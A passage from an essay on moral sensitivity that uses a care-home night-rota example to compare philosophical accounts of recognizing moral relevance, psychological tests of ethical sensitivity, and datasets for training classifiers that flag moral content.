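The word "vulnerable" also needs interpreting. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), by a team that includes Kurt Gray, reports twelve studies that trace political disagreement about morality to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. One reader of the care-home notes might see the resident as the likely victim, another the carer who loses pay, and a third the families who struggle with the fees. A builder who adopts a seemingly simpler harm criterion instead of a list of five domains or ten questions still has to decide whose harm counts and how easily each person can be hurt.

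Both psychological accounts are also limited because they describe what people regard as moral, which can differ from what is morally relevant. A detector based on either account is a good guide to moral relevance only where those people are good judges of it.

### Why the choice depends on moral theory

Different moral theories call for different detectors. The clearest case is the kind of utilitarianism that Jeremy Bentham may have held, on which every choice presents the same task of producing as much happiness as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning notes that such a theory leaves no moral issue to spot. Even choosing a rota or a font is a moral matter, so a consistent follower of Bentham would not need a detector and would go straight to estimating consequences.

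Other utilitarians, such as John Stuart Mill and R. M. Hare, thought that people should mostly follow familiar rules and calculate consequences only when those rules would mislead them, so people do need to recognize the unusual cases. A detector based on this view might let most rotas through under a rule such as "give the client what he asks for", but flag this one because the rule leads to a bedsore. A detector would need to look for a person's ties to parents or country only if the theory behind it included duties of loyalty to them.

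Even Bentham's follower has a reason to be selective, because resources are limited. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral problems by their breadth (how many people or other entities one treats as relevant) and their depth (how much inference it takes to work out how they affect one another). Any system with finite computing power has to trade breadth against depth. The care-home assistant could briefly consider every resident, employee and relative, or it could follow one resident's night hour by hour until the sore appears. A quick first pass that directs the deeper reasoning is therefore useful on any moral theory. But someone has to choose what the first pass looks for, and a utilitarian would choose large effects on welfare, while someone else might choose broken promises.

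Designers who distrust fixed rules run into the same problem. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate language models as moral assistants, accepts that no moral precept holds in every context. It instead has the assistant consider how a set of abstract values, such as loyalty, bears on each scenario. The designers fix those values beforehand because, the paper argues, nobody could assess the moral significance of an action's consequences without some background moral theory.

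In *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, Hooker looks for a way to set morality apart without begging the question against any theory of it. He thinks the most promising idea, though it needs repair, is that morality is necessarily connected with reactions such as guilt and resentment, while the rules of a club or of etiquette are not. A builder could apply this idea by having the assistant ask whether anyone affected by the rota would resent it, as the resident's daughter might. But people also resent price rises and parking fines, so the assistant would do better to ask whether anyone would be *right* to resent the rota, which it can't answer without moral views of its own.

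### Why a fixed list falls short

Suppose a builder has settled on a theory and listed the features it makes relevant. There are two reasons to doubt that the list would work as it stands.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues for what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or make no difference at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which Dancy wrote, illustrates this first with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no longer any reason at all to believe that it is red. Dancy thinks reasons for action work similarly. That an act is illegal usually counts against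 it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it may be a reason to go ahead.

Under the new night rota, for example, the carer sleeps and nobody opens bedroom doors at two in the morning. Most residents benefit from the undisturbed night, but the resident who needs turning gets a pressure sore from it. A detector that lists "undisturbed sleep" as a benefit would count it in the rota's favour even for this resident, the one person who could be badly hurt.

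Critics reply that examples like this concern superficial reasons. Undisturbed sleep matters because it is comfortable and healthy, and where it isn't, the deeper reasons still count in the usual direction. Some critics hold that certain features, such as causing suffering, always count in the same direction. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, thinks that even pain can be morally insignificant, for instance when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test. One could answer that the pain still counts slightly against drawing the blood. A builder doesn't have to resolve this, because the facts in care notes are mostly of the superficial kind, and the direction in which those count clearly varies.

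Holism also limits how well a builder can test a list by changing one fact in a vignette and seeing whether anything changes morally. James Rachels used this method with two stories about a greedy cousin who wants a boy dead. In one, the cousin drowns the boy in the bath, and in the other, he finds him drowning and does nothing. The cousin seems equally bad in both, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. Shelly Kagan called this kind of inference the additive fallacy, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make one in another, where it combines with different facts. If deleting a line from the care notes leaves the right answer unchanged, that shows only that the line doesn't matter alongside those notes.

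Holism mainly undermines the idea that a feature always counts in the same moral direction. A list that marked sleep as relevant, without saying whether it counted for or against an action, would be right about all the residents. But whether a feature is relevant at all can also depend on context. Tsu imagines a man who has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on their date. Most people would include promises on a list of morally relevant features, but nobody would include shoelaces. The man still has to connect the laces in his hand with the promise, and Tsu notes that someone who takes promises very seriously might fail to do so after a long day at work. Similarly, including "Do your duty" on a detector's list doesn't help unless the system can recognize that a remark between the laundry and the visiting times describes a duty.

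Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but defend a list of morally relevant features. They argue that wise people reliably notice what matters with finite minds, so the number of potentially relevant features must be manageable. When a feature's relevance varies, the rule can include the exceptions. For example, keeping a promise counts in favour of an act unless someone coerced you into making the promise. Tsu objects that the exceptions soon need their own exceptions, because keeping a coerced promise does count in favour of an act if you promised not to hurt innocent people. He compares a wise person to an art critic, who only has to respond to what is in a painting and doesn't need a catalogue of everything that could matter in one. This comparison fairly describes what good critics do but doesn't explain how they do it.

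The second reason for doubt is that even with a perfect list, the system would still have to work out which of the countless facts in front of it fall under the list. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem, or sometimes the relevance problem. Tsu retells an example by Daniel Dennett in which a robot has to remove a time bomb from a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. The robot is still checking facts against its rules of relevance when the bomb goes off. Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, apply the problem to ethics. They argue that the problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot capture all of morality, and that people can master morality without them.

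Tsu treats the frame problem as an obstacle for AI but not for people. His argument is about machines that work through a set of rules, so it applies less well to language models. To explain how people manage, Tsu draws on connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network that recognizes new things by their resemblance to typical examples. Language models are also neural networks, and they don't search through a list of relevance rules before they answer. They may well avoid the robot's paralysis but still pick out the wrong facts.

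### Three claims about judgement

None of the criteria above is morally neutral. It doesn't follow that a person or a machine that applies one has judged the case in hand. "Recognizing a moral issue already involves judging it" could mean at least three things:

- **The verdict claim.** Recognizing that the night rota is morally relevant requires an overall verdict on it, such as that the home should not adopt the sleeping shift.
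- **The consideration claim.** It requires no verdict, only a judgement that some fact in the case counts morally, such as the resident's need.
- **The background claim.** It requires no moral judgement about this case, only general moral commitments that were there beforehand, such as that people's pain matters.

The consideration claim takes its form from W. D. Ross's short 1930 list of what he called prima facie duties, which include keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, and not injuring others. Such a duty counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. You can judge that breaking a promise makes an act worse in one respect and still think you should break it to help an injured stranger. Dancy calls principles of this kind contributory, in contrast to absolute principles, under which every act of a certain type is wrong overall.

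Psychologists use the word "judgement" for several different responses. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2020) sorts them into four classes. Evaluations call something good or bad, and people can make them about almost anything. Norm judgements say that an act is permissible, required or forbidden, usually before anyone has done it. Wrongness judgements concern intentional violations of moral norms and depend on the person's reasons. For example, it isn't wrong for a father to hurt his daughter when he is pulling sea-urchin spines out of her foot. Blame judgements concern how much blame someone deserves.

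The verdict claim is about norm judgements, in this case whether the home may adopt the sleeping shift. The assistant has a draft rota and nobody has acted yet, so there is nobody to blame and no violation to call wrong.

Evaluating something as good or bad is hard to separate from recognizing that it is morally relevant. Malle reports that the brain begins to respond differently to morally bad and good things within 300 to 600 milliseconds. He allows that this early response may not be specifically moral, but says it prepares a person to examine the thing for moral significance. People may therefore do some sorting into good and bad before they recognize a moral issue. But this sorting falls well short of a verdict. Someone who sees one person shove another to the ground may quickly evaluate it as bad, then change their mind on learning that the shove was meant to save the other person.

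People can also judge wrongness very fast. In an experiment that Malle describes, participants saw words for actions and said whether each action was morally wrong. Almost 80 percent of them averaged under half a second, although they missed 30 percent of the wrong actions and called 32 percent of the others wrong. With a limit of 800 milliseconds, these error rates fell to 12 and 10 percent. A judgement this fast could easily feel like noticing, so people's impression that they noticed first and judged later is weak evidence that they did.

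### Doubt and disagreement

A person can be sure that something moral is at stake without knowing what to do about it. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who couldn't decide whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French forces in England. When he went to Sartre for advice, the student had already picked out his mother's need and his country's as the things that mattered, and had not given the same importance to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform.

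The care-home manager could be in the same position. After reading the line about turning, he may wonder for days whether a shorter waking shift would do, whether a pressure-relieving mattress would help, or whether higher fees would force another resident to leave. All that time he recognizes that the resident's need bears on his choice, even though he hasn't reached a verdict, so recognition doesn't require one.

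Saying that the sleeping shift would be wrong if nothing counted in its favour is another way of saying that the resident's need counts against it. A defender of the verdict claim might call this the manager's provisional verdict, but that would only restate the consideration claim.

Disagreement supports the same conclusion. Gert observes that two people may agree about the kind of violation involved and still differ over whether to allow it. For example, both sides of a debate over motorway speed limits can see that a lower limit takes a small freedom from millions of drivers and saves some lives, but they rank the lost freedom and the deaths differently. The manager and the resident's daughter could likewise agree on every relevant feature of the rota and still reach different verdicts, so recognizing the features can't depend on the verdict.

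People don't always agree even on what is at stake. Gert himself says they may disagree about whether an act breaks a rule at all, or whether morality protects animals and foetuses. When opponents do agree on what is at stake, they do so because they share some moral judgements, for example that pain counts and that a home owes its residents care. Their agreement shows that people can recognize what is at stake without reaching a verdict, but not that they can do so without judging that something counts.

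It seems possible to recognize that a fact counts without knowing which way. Suppose the notes add that the resident has twice told the night carer to leave her alone. That is plainly relevant, but it might count for the sleeping shift, because she wants to be left in peace, or against it, because somebody should be awake to find out whether she was in pain. A sensible assistant would flag the remark before deciding. Some AI models score a consideration's relevance separately from its valence, which would make little sense if nobody could know one without the other. The consideration claim is therefore more defensible in a weak form, where the judgement is only that a fact counts somehow, and its direction and weight are still open.

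### Rules of salience, loaded words and "nothing moral here"

The philosopher Barbara Herman holds that people need moral rules to notice anything morally relevant. She works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, whose test for an action is whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. To apply the test, people must first describe what they propose to do, including the features that matter morally. If a manager describes his plan only as "reformatting a spreadsheet", it will pass the test whatever else it involves. Herman's solution is a set of "rules of moral salience", which make features such as lying, stealing or helping stand out. Their content comes from Kant's requirement to treat people always as ends in themselves.

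If Herman is right, recognition depends on moral commitments but not on a verdict, which comes later, from Kant's test. According to a passage Tsu quotes, the rules of salience "cannot be very complex" and leave out the exceptions that rules for overall judgement would need. For the night rota, a rule might draw attention to the fact that someone who relies on the home will go without care. Kant's test would then determine whether the home may still adopt the shift. Herman's argument therefore supports separating recognition from verdicts. It also supports the background claim, since a person has the rules before the case comes up.

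Tsu rejects Herman's rules because they sometimes pick out things that don't matter, like the pain of a blood test, and miss things that do, like the shoelaces. Following John McDowell, he argues that people see what is morally salient because they have mastered the concept within a shared form of life, much as they can tell an appeal from an assertion without consulting a definition. Yet someone who grows up in a form of life acquires its moral outlook along with its other habits. Tsu and Herman disagree about whether this background consists of rules, but both their accounts require a background.

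Both accounts also suggest that the background can be faulty. Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, points out that people grow up with the values of their society, some decent and some the product of unjust institutions. She describes moral literacy as a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge, and says that knowing a collection of facts isn't literacy in any field. Someone who can date the great operas of the nineteenth century but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. A manager from a home where residents routinely lay unturned might know all about pressure sores and still overlook the line in the notes. The management researcher Scott Reynolds found that people's general moral outlook affects which issues they recognize, as one would expect from the background claim.

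Another argument against separation concerns words such as "callous", "brave" or "cruel", which philosophers call thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning observes that people plainly recognize callousness when they see it, and that the ability to describe situations in such terms is crucial to moral reasoning. Anyone who recognizes the sleeping shift as neglect has already counted something against it. Murdoch makes the same point about describing a resident as "demanding". A detector that outputs "neglect" likewise marks the situation as bad as well as morally relevant.

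Applying a thick word to an act does not settle whether the act is right. A triage nurse who walks past a screaming patient to reach a silent one may look callous but be acting rightly. It is also possible to recognize moral relevance without using a thick word. The assistant could report, without any evaluative term, that nobody will turn the resident between ten at night and six in the morning. The evaluation would then lie in choosing to report that fact rather than another true one, such as that nobody will water the plants during those hours. Choosing it *because it matters morally* means judging that it counts. Thick concepts therefore give some support to the consideration claim but none to the verdict claim.

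The best argument for the verdict claim comes from negative answers. If nothing in a situation is morally relevant, then nothing counts morally against any of the options, so all are permissible. A detector output of "nothing moral here" for the night rota therefore amounts to a bad norm judgement, namely that the home may adopt the sleeping shift.

The inference is sound, but its converse is not. An act can be permissible and still have morally relevant features, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to help an injured person. A detector's "yes" therefore implies no verdict on the act. A "yes" is also much easier to justify than an outright "no", because it requires only one relevant fact, whereas the "no" requires every fact in the case to be irrelevant, including facts about shoelaces and other things that no list would mention.

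A missing flag means only that the system detected nothing morally relevant, not that nothing relevant was there or that the system judged the act permissible. John, who doesn't notice the standing woman's discomfort on the train, hasn't concluded that he may keep his seat, because he hasn't considered the question. In deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, "permissible" and "not forbidden" are equivalent, but Malle notes that people don't treat them as equivalent when they answer survey questions. Failing to see a reason against an act differs even more from judging it permissible.

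The objection does apply to systems that treat the absence of a flag as permission. If an assistant sends out every rota that its detector hasn't flagged, it in effect approves the sleeping shift, even though no part of the system assessed whether the shift was permissible. A designer can avoid some of this by having the detector report that it found nothing and list what it looked for. The manager would then at least know whether the detector had checked the residents' notes.

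The verdict claim therefore fails, except for someone who seriously asserts that nothing in a case is morally relevant, since that assertion commits them to a verdict. The weak form of the consideration claim holds for anyone who recognizes a fact *as* morally relevant. To call a fact morally relevant is to say that it bears on what ought to be done, so a person who sees the line about turning as morally relevant has judged that it counts, even if they can't yet say how much or in which direction.

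Flagging a situation correctly requires less. Joan can attend to the woman's discomfort without thinking of it as a moral matter, and a classifier can flag the care-home notes because they resemble examples that people marked as moral. The background claim is enough for cases like these, and a classifier need not hold the commitments itself. The people who chose the criterion and labelled the examples hold them, and those people did have to judge, case by case, that something was morally relevant.

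## Measuring how well people notice moral issues

Psychologists who test moral sensitivity have to decide in advance what there is to notice, much as someone building a classifier needs people to label examples. They also have to find out what a person noticed without drawing attention to it. If a researcher asks the care-home manager "Does this rota raise an ethical issue?", the manager will start looking for one and may notice the line about turning only because he was asked.

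### The Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test

Muriel Bebeau and James Rest designed the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test in the early 1980s, and in 1985 they and C. M. Yamoor published studies of how well it worked. Jordan considers it one of the most rigorous measures in the field. As Bebeau describes it, the test goes like this:

1. A dental student listens to a short taped drama, usually a conversation between a dentist and a patient. The script contains ethical problems that dentists often meet, but nobody in it announces them. Each form of the test has four dramas.
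2. At a certain point the student takes over the dentist's role and replies aloud, in the words he or she would actually use.
3. The student then answers a series of probe questions about how he or she understood the situation.
4. Raters read a transcript and score it, usually on a three-point scale. They look at whether the student picked up the characteristics of the patient that matter for the patient's care, and whether the student recognized the dentist's responsibilities.

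The raters score what the student recognized and ignore the quality of the solution. Suppose that in one drama a pensioner agrees to an expensive crown by saying "whatever you think best". A student who books the appointment without comment would score low on noticing the patient's finances. Another might say, "I know money is tight, but I'd still go for the crown." That may be poor advice, but it would score well because the student noticed the money. This scoring is meant to separate sensitivity, Rest's first component, from judgement, his second.

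In *Adaptation and Validation of a Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Teaching*, Maxwell, Boon and colleagues (2020) adapted the method for teachers, using four-minute animated videos. Their probe questions, based on the dental ones, first ask what the respondent would say, why, and how the other people would react. They then ask whose well-being, interests or feelings are at stake and who has obligations to whom. Because these later questions contain hints, the first answer is the best evidence of what a teacher noticed unaided. But the raters check the whole set of answers against a list of nine features per video, so the total doesn't show which features a teacher mentioned only after a hint.

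The figures Jordan gives for the dental test's reliability are mostly good. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Different raters' scores correlated at .87. When students took the test twice, about two weeks apart, the average correlation was .69, or .90 after a standard adjustment for the length of a test. The adjustment estimates the reliability of a test *n* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

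*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .69 and *n* = 4, this gives .90, so the lower figure seems to be for a single drama and the higher one for all four together.

Consistency between the dramas was weaker. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was .61 for first-year students and .78 for third-years. Applying the same formula backwards to the first-years' .61 for four dramas gives an average correlation of about .28 between one drama and another. A first-year who noticed the issues in one conversation was only slightly more likely than others to notice them in the next. One case is therefore weak evidence of a person's general ability, yet eight of the fourteen measures in Jordan's review give each respondent a single case. Testing a machine on one or two vignettes carries the same risk of misjudging its general ability.

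The scoring key also has moral content. Dental experts chose the issues for the original test. For the teaching test, Maxwell and colleagues worked with practising teachers to agree on the nine most important features of each video, including that teachers should not engage in ethnic or social stereotyping. Respondents can get a point without reaching a verdict, but the people who wrote the key had already judged what counts. Jordan finds it surprising that researchers in this field hardly discuss what makes an issue moral. Many take their issues from a professional code, and she points out that such codes are incomplete. The Ford recall coordinator later wrote that he had broken neither the law nor professional standards when he voted to leave the Pinto on the road. A test scored by those standards alone could have missed what troubled him afterwards.

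### Questions that give the answer away

The tests in Jordan's review differ a good deal in how much they tell the respondent. The table shows six of them.

| Respondents | Material | Task | Told that it concerned ethics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental students | Four taped dramas | Reply to the patient, then answer probe questions | Yes |
| Medical students | One written case containing seven to nine ethical issues | List all the ethical issues | Yes |
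| Executives and business students | One written case | Rate statements such as that the situation has very important ethical aspects | Yes |
| Television viewers | A news report on a hit-and-run accident | Talk about the report in an interview on "opinions about TV news" | No |
| Auditors | Three accounting cases | List any problems and rate their importance | No |
| Market researchers and students | One written case | Describe the issues and rate their importance | No |

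The executives' task gives the strongest hint that the case raises a moral issue. Someone who would not have thought of the case in moral terms can read the statement about ethical aspects, look back over the case, find something that fits and agree. They can even agree without finding anything, because they don't have to name a feature. The medical students had to name the issues themselves, which is harder, but they still knew from the instruction that there were issues to find.

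Darcia Narvaez, one of Rest's collaborators, distinguished moral perception, which is realizing that a situation is a moral one, from moral interpretation, which is working out what is going on in it. Jordan explains that when a test announces its subject, respondents no longer need to realize that the situation is a moral one. This applies even to the dental test, because students hear no leading question before they first reply but know that the test is about professional ethics. The test therefore measures how well people find moral issues when they are already looking for them. This is useful for checking whether students have absorbed a course, but it doesn't show whether a busy dentist would notice such issues at work.

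Tests that offer a list of possible issues to tick help the respondent still more. Maxwell and colleagues reject them because real situations don't come with a list. They also distrust questionnaires that ask people to rate their own sensitivity, because people may want to look good. Self-ratings are also flawed because people who regularly miss moral issues have no way of knowing how many they have missed.

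Without being prompted to consider ethics, the 111 television viewers who were interviewed mentioned, on average, about half of the general features that the researchers had listed for the hit-and-run report. They mentioned only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in how the station had reported the accident, and 1.7 of the 6 groups of people whom the reporting might affect. These low numbers may partly reflect the method. A viewer who thinks the interview is about television news may notice that the report intrudes on a grieving family but not think it worth mentioning. Concealing the purpose therefore leads researchers to undercount the issues people notice, while revealing it leads them to overcount what people would notice unprompted. Jordan's review describes no experiment that gave two groups the same case and told only one of them that it concerned ethics, so the size of either error is hard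 to estimate.

Most of these tests also measure only something like recall. Every drama or case contains moral issues, so a respondent who raised every conceivable worry would score well. The auditors' test is better in this respect because its author, Karcher, wrote three versions of each case, one with a serious ethical problem, one with a minor problem and one with none. Researchers can use the version without a problem to count false alarms, which they need to do to measure precision.

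### Whether high scorers are really more sensitive

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Jordan finds that researchers have done reasonably well at getting experts to confirm that the cases are realistic and contain the intended issues, but much less well at showing that scores relate to other factors as expected. For example, training should raise sensitivity, and third-year dental students did outscore first-years. But in other professions researchers found no benefit from education or experience, and among market researchers formal ethics education was associated with lower scores. Results for age were also mixed. Researchers checked whether people score similarly when retested for only four of the fourteen measures, and only two of those four gave adequate results.

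Some measures look doubtful. In one test of auditors, the respondent reads a file that includes reassuring information about a client's ethics and estimates the risk of fraud. A lower estimate counts as greater sensitivity, so a trusting auditor who overlooked the fraud would score very well. *An Advanced Measure of Moral Sensitivity in Business* doubts that earlier instruments of this kind assess moral sensitivity at all. Researchers had described as many as nineteen measures since the early 1980s, but Bebeau counted only three with extensive validation: the dental test, a version of it about elderly patients, and the Racial Ethical Sensitivity Test.

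The last of these, which uses videotaped scenes of racial intolerance in schools, bears on whether noticing moral issues depends on moral commitments. Jordan reports that scores on it were not significantly related to a measure of multicultural knowledge and awareness. Among 58 students, scores on a later computer version correlated at .59 with a measure of attitudes to gender equality. We would expect this correlation if people need general moral commitments to notice that something matters morally, but also if people who care about equality talk about it more in interviews. A correlation in so small a group can't separate the two explanations.

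### Sensitivity and the Defining Issues Test

If noticing and judging are different abilities, some people should be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers usually check this by comparing sensitivity scores with scores on Rest's Defining Issues Test, a test of moral judgement from the early 1970s.

The original version has six stories, each presenting a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. Respondents decide what the person in each story should do, then rate and rank twelve considerations by how much they matter to the decision. Some concern personal interests, some concern following laws and norms, and some appeal to broader moral ideals that could justify or criticize those norms. The traditional score reflects how high a respondent ranks the last kind, and the decision about the drug doesn't affect it. The test therefore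 gives people the considerations that a sensitivity test would ask them to come up with, and measures only how they rank them.

Jordan reports that scores on the two tests correlated at .51 among first-year dental students and .24 among third-years. The correlation for third-years was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common, which was about 26 percent for the first-years and 6 percent for the third-years.

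These figures support the view that the abilities are distinct, but less strongly than they appear to, partly because unreliable tests correlate less strongly than the abilities they measure. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the Defining Issues Test has a reliability of about .80, and we use the figures for consistency between dramas as the dental test's reliability, the correction raises .51 to about .73 and .24 to about .30. On that estimate, noticing and judging were quite closely linked in beginners.

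The drop between the first and third years is also uncertain. Jordan lists 130 students in the older group, but a correlation of .24 among 130 people would have been significant, so the figure must come from fewer students, probably under 70. If the first-year figure came from a similar number, the difference between .51 and .24 might be due to chance. These data therefore can't establish that the two abilities separate with professional training, though they could, for instance if students learn to spot the standard problems of dentistry whatever their general moral outlook.

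A correlation also doesn't show whether the ability to recognize a moral issue includes the ability to judge it. Scores for two distinct abilities can correlate because articulate students do well on both tests. And even if recognizing an issue always included a small judgement that some fact is morally relevant, the correlation could be low, because the Defining Issues Test measures a much more elaborate kind of judgement.

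Jagger (2011), in *Ethical Sensitivity*, followed students over time, which helps a little in working out which ability comes first. She measured computing undergraduates' ethical sensitivity and recorded how their Defining Issues Test scores changed with an ethics course. The average score did not improve significantly, but students' sensitivity had a significant effect on how their moral judgement developed. Jagger concludes that courses should build sensitivity first, as a foundation for judgement. This may be right, since a student who sees nothing at stake in a case has little reason to practise reasoning about it. But the more sensitive students may also have been keener, and so would have gained more from any course.

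### Consequences, rules and what people recognize

In two studies published in 2006, Scott Reynolds found that people's moral outlook affects which issues they recognize. He compared two leanings, utilitarianism, which here means attending to the consequences of an act, and formalism, which means attending to whether it follows rules and norms. Jordan lists 120 business executives in the first study and 33 business students in the second. They read a case about a customer and an order for medical products, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements about it. Reynolds varied whether the case involved harm to someone and whether somebody violated a norm of behaviour.

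Both harm and a broken norm made people more likely to see the case as an ethical one. Neither a formalist nor a utilitarian leaning made people more sensitive overall, but formalists treated both harm and the broken norm as signs of a moral issue, while utilitarians responded only to harm. Jordan also reports that the effect of harm depended on people's formalism even when no norm had been broken, and that more formalist respondents were more sensitive when harm was present.

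Suppose nobody on the sleeping shift turns the resident for a week, contrary to her care plan, and by luck she develops no sore. Based on Reynolds's results, a manager who thinks in terms of rules would be more likely to see an ethical issue here than one who thinks in terms of consequences. If she does develop a sore, both managers should see the issue.

It is less clear that the second manager failed to *notice* anything in the lucky week. Reynolds asked people whether they agreed that the situation had very important ethical aspects, and one of his three questions was whether they would report it to an ethics committee. A utilitarian who saw the broken norm but thought it trivial because nobody was hurt would give the same low ratings as one who overlooked it. The studies therefore show that people's moral outlook affects what they *count* as an ethical issue, but not whether it also affects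 what they notice. Testing that would require asking people which facts stood out before anyone mentions ethics. The same ambiguity would affect a classifier trained on such ratings, because it would learn both what its labellers noticed and how important they thought it was.

### The dispute over moral "pop-out"

Some psychologists have looked for an effect of morality much earlier, in the first fraction of a second. In three experiments reported in 2014, Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel flashed strings of letters on a screen for about a twentieth of a second, covered them with a pattern, and asked participants whether each string was a word. Some words were moral, such as "kill" and "should", and others were not, such as "die" and "could".

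Participants correctly identified the moral words more often than the non-moral words. This advantage appeared only when the words were on screen just long enough to be ambiguous, not when they were shown too briefly to see or long enough to read easily. Gantman and Van Bavel found that the advantage didn't depend on how arousing, pleasant or extreme the words were. They called it the moral pop-out effect and took it as evidence that moral concerns affect what people become aware of.

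Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl objected in 2015 that the moral words were also related to one another. Reading "victim" makes "punishment" easier to recognize a moment later, because the first word activates related words in memory, a process called semantic priming. The nonmoral words were unrelated, so they could not prime one another. Firestone and Scholl used the same method with words about fashion, such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", and these popped out too. Since human vision is presumably not specially tuned to fashion, they concluded that the effect comes from memory and has nothing to do with morality.

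Gantman and Van Bavel replied that the same result can have different causes, so even if fashion words pop out because of priming, moral words may not. They also pointed to the role of motivation. In further experiments, published in 2016, the advantage of moral words shrank after participants were exposed to an example of justice being done. If people look out for moral matters because they want justice, satisfying that desire should make them less alert, but it isn't obvious why it would weaken the links between words in memory.

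The point about several causes is logically sound, but the original experiments are still weak evidence, because priming predicts their main result without any assumption about morality. The justice experiments are better evidence, although a story about justice could change which words come easily to mind as well as what people want. In either case, recognizing the word "kill" is very different from recognizing that a line in a care plan matters when that line contains no moral vocabulary.

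Firestone and Scholl's objection is useful for designing tests of noticing. If related words prime one another, related vignettes may too. A person who has just read three cases about neglected patients will probably approach the fourth with neglect in mind, even if the instructions never mention ethics. Mixing the moral cases into a larger number of ordinary ones would reduce this priming.

### The same act in moral or pragmatic terms

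In three experiments, Van Bavel and three colleagues (2012) had people evaluate a wide variety of actions, sometimes as morally good or bad and sometimes in nonmoral terms, such as whether they were good or bad pragmatically. Because the actions were the same, any difference between the moral and nonmoral evaluations had to come from how participants were thinking about them.

Moral evaluations were faster and more extreme, and they correlated more strongly with the belief that everybody, or nobody, should do the action. Participants could switch between the two ways of evaluating from one action to the next, so neither was a fixed response to the action.

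Such fast moral evaluations, like the half-second judgements of wrongness that Malle describes, could leave a person with no sense of a stage at which the act was morally relevant but not yet good or bad. But the experiments don't show that such a stage is impossible, because participants had to evaluate the action every time and couldn't just say that it raised a moral question. Participants were also told when to think morally, which a person has to do unprompted to count as sensitive. The study therefore shows what happens after someone adopts a moral point of view, but not what leads people to adopt one.

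### Ethical fading

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick have argued that organizations often lead people away from that point of view. In a 2004 article, they introduced the term "ethical fading" for a process in which people lose sight of the moral aspects of a decision, so they can act in their own interest and still believe they have kept to their principles. They described it as a form of self-deception and named four factors that contribute to it.

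The most obvious is euphemism. A manager who calls leaving residents unattended at night "rationalizing night cover" is less troubled by it. Another is repetition, since each small departure from good practice makes the next seem normal. The Ford recall coordinator's worry about safety similarly faded with time in the job. People also misjudge what caused a harm, for example by blaming an individual for a fault in the system or by overlooking harm that results from doing nothing. Finally, people see a decision from their own position and find it difficult to see it as the resident would.

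Experiments that the same two researchers published in 1999 show how a business frame can have this effect. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to cut their emissions. Some learned that there would be inspections, with a small chance of a small fine for cheating. These participants cooperated less than those who faced no penalty. Participants tended to see an ethical choice when there was no fine, but the fine seemed to shift them toward seeing a business decision, in which it made sense to compare the cost of complying with the expected fine. Jordan reports that participants who saw the dilemma as an ethical decision were more likely to cooperate than those who saw it as a business, personal, environmental or legal one.

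Cause and effect may be partly reversed in that last comparison, since people who had decided to cheat had a motive to call the decision a business matter. But the researchers controlled who heard about the fine, so the fine itself did reduce cooperation. A plausible explanation is that it changed how people framed the decision.

Other evidence fits less well. Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver gave one of two workplace scenarios to 291 professionals who gather information about rival companies, and asked them to list the issues that the main character would consider important. Some versions included moral language, such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation", and others used neutral wording. Jordan reports that the wording made no significant difference to how often people raised ethical or legal issues. The size of the possible consequences did matter, as did a belief that other people would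 consider the act wrong. People were also more likely to raise such issues when the setting was more competitive, though one might expect competition to distract them from ethics. Jordan suggests that competition makes people alert to danger. The researchers also counted legal concerns as moral ones, so some of these respondents may have been worried about lawsuits.

Jordan thinks a few moral words may have been too weak to create a moral frame. That seems reasonable. The studies also differ because Butterfield and his colleagues tested whether adding moral language would reveal an issue, whereas ethical fading is about language that hides one. In a closer test of ethical fading, researchers would describe the same rota to some managers as "rationalizing night cover" and to others as "leaving residents unattended from ten until six", then ask each manager what they would want to know before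 approving it. Researchers can vary the wording of an AI agent's task in the same way.

Tenbrunsel and Messick concluded that teaching people to reason about moral problems, as most ethics courses do, can't help someone who believes that the decision in front of him is about costs.

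## Labelling text and training a classifier to flag moral content

If wording can hide a moral issue from a manager, it is an even bigger problem for a program that has only the text. To build a program that flags moral content, researchers collect texts, have people label them, and adjust a model until its answers mostly match the labels, then test it on labelled texts they held back. Most take their labels from moral foundations theory and use one or both of two large public collections of social media posts.

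### What annotators marked as non-moral

The older collection is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues published in 2020. It contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. At least three of 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet. They chose from ten moral labels, a virtue and a vice for each foundation (care and harm, for example), or marked the tweet "non-moral".

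Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did the same for 16,123 comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the best five for most of the work. An annotator took each comment through four steps:

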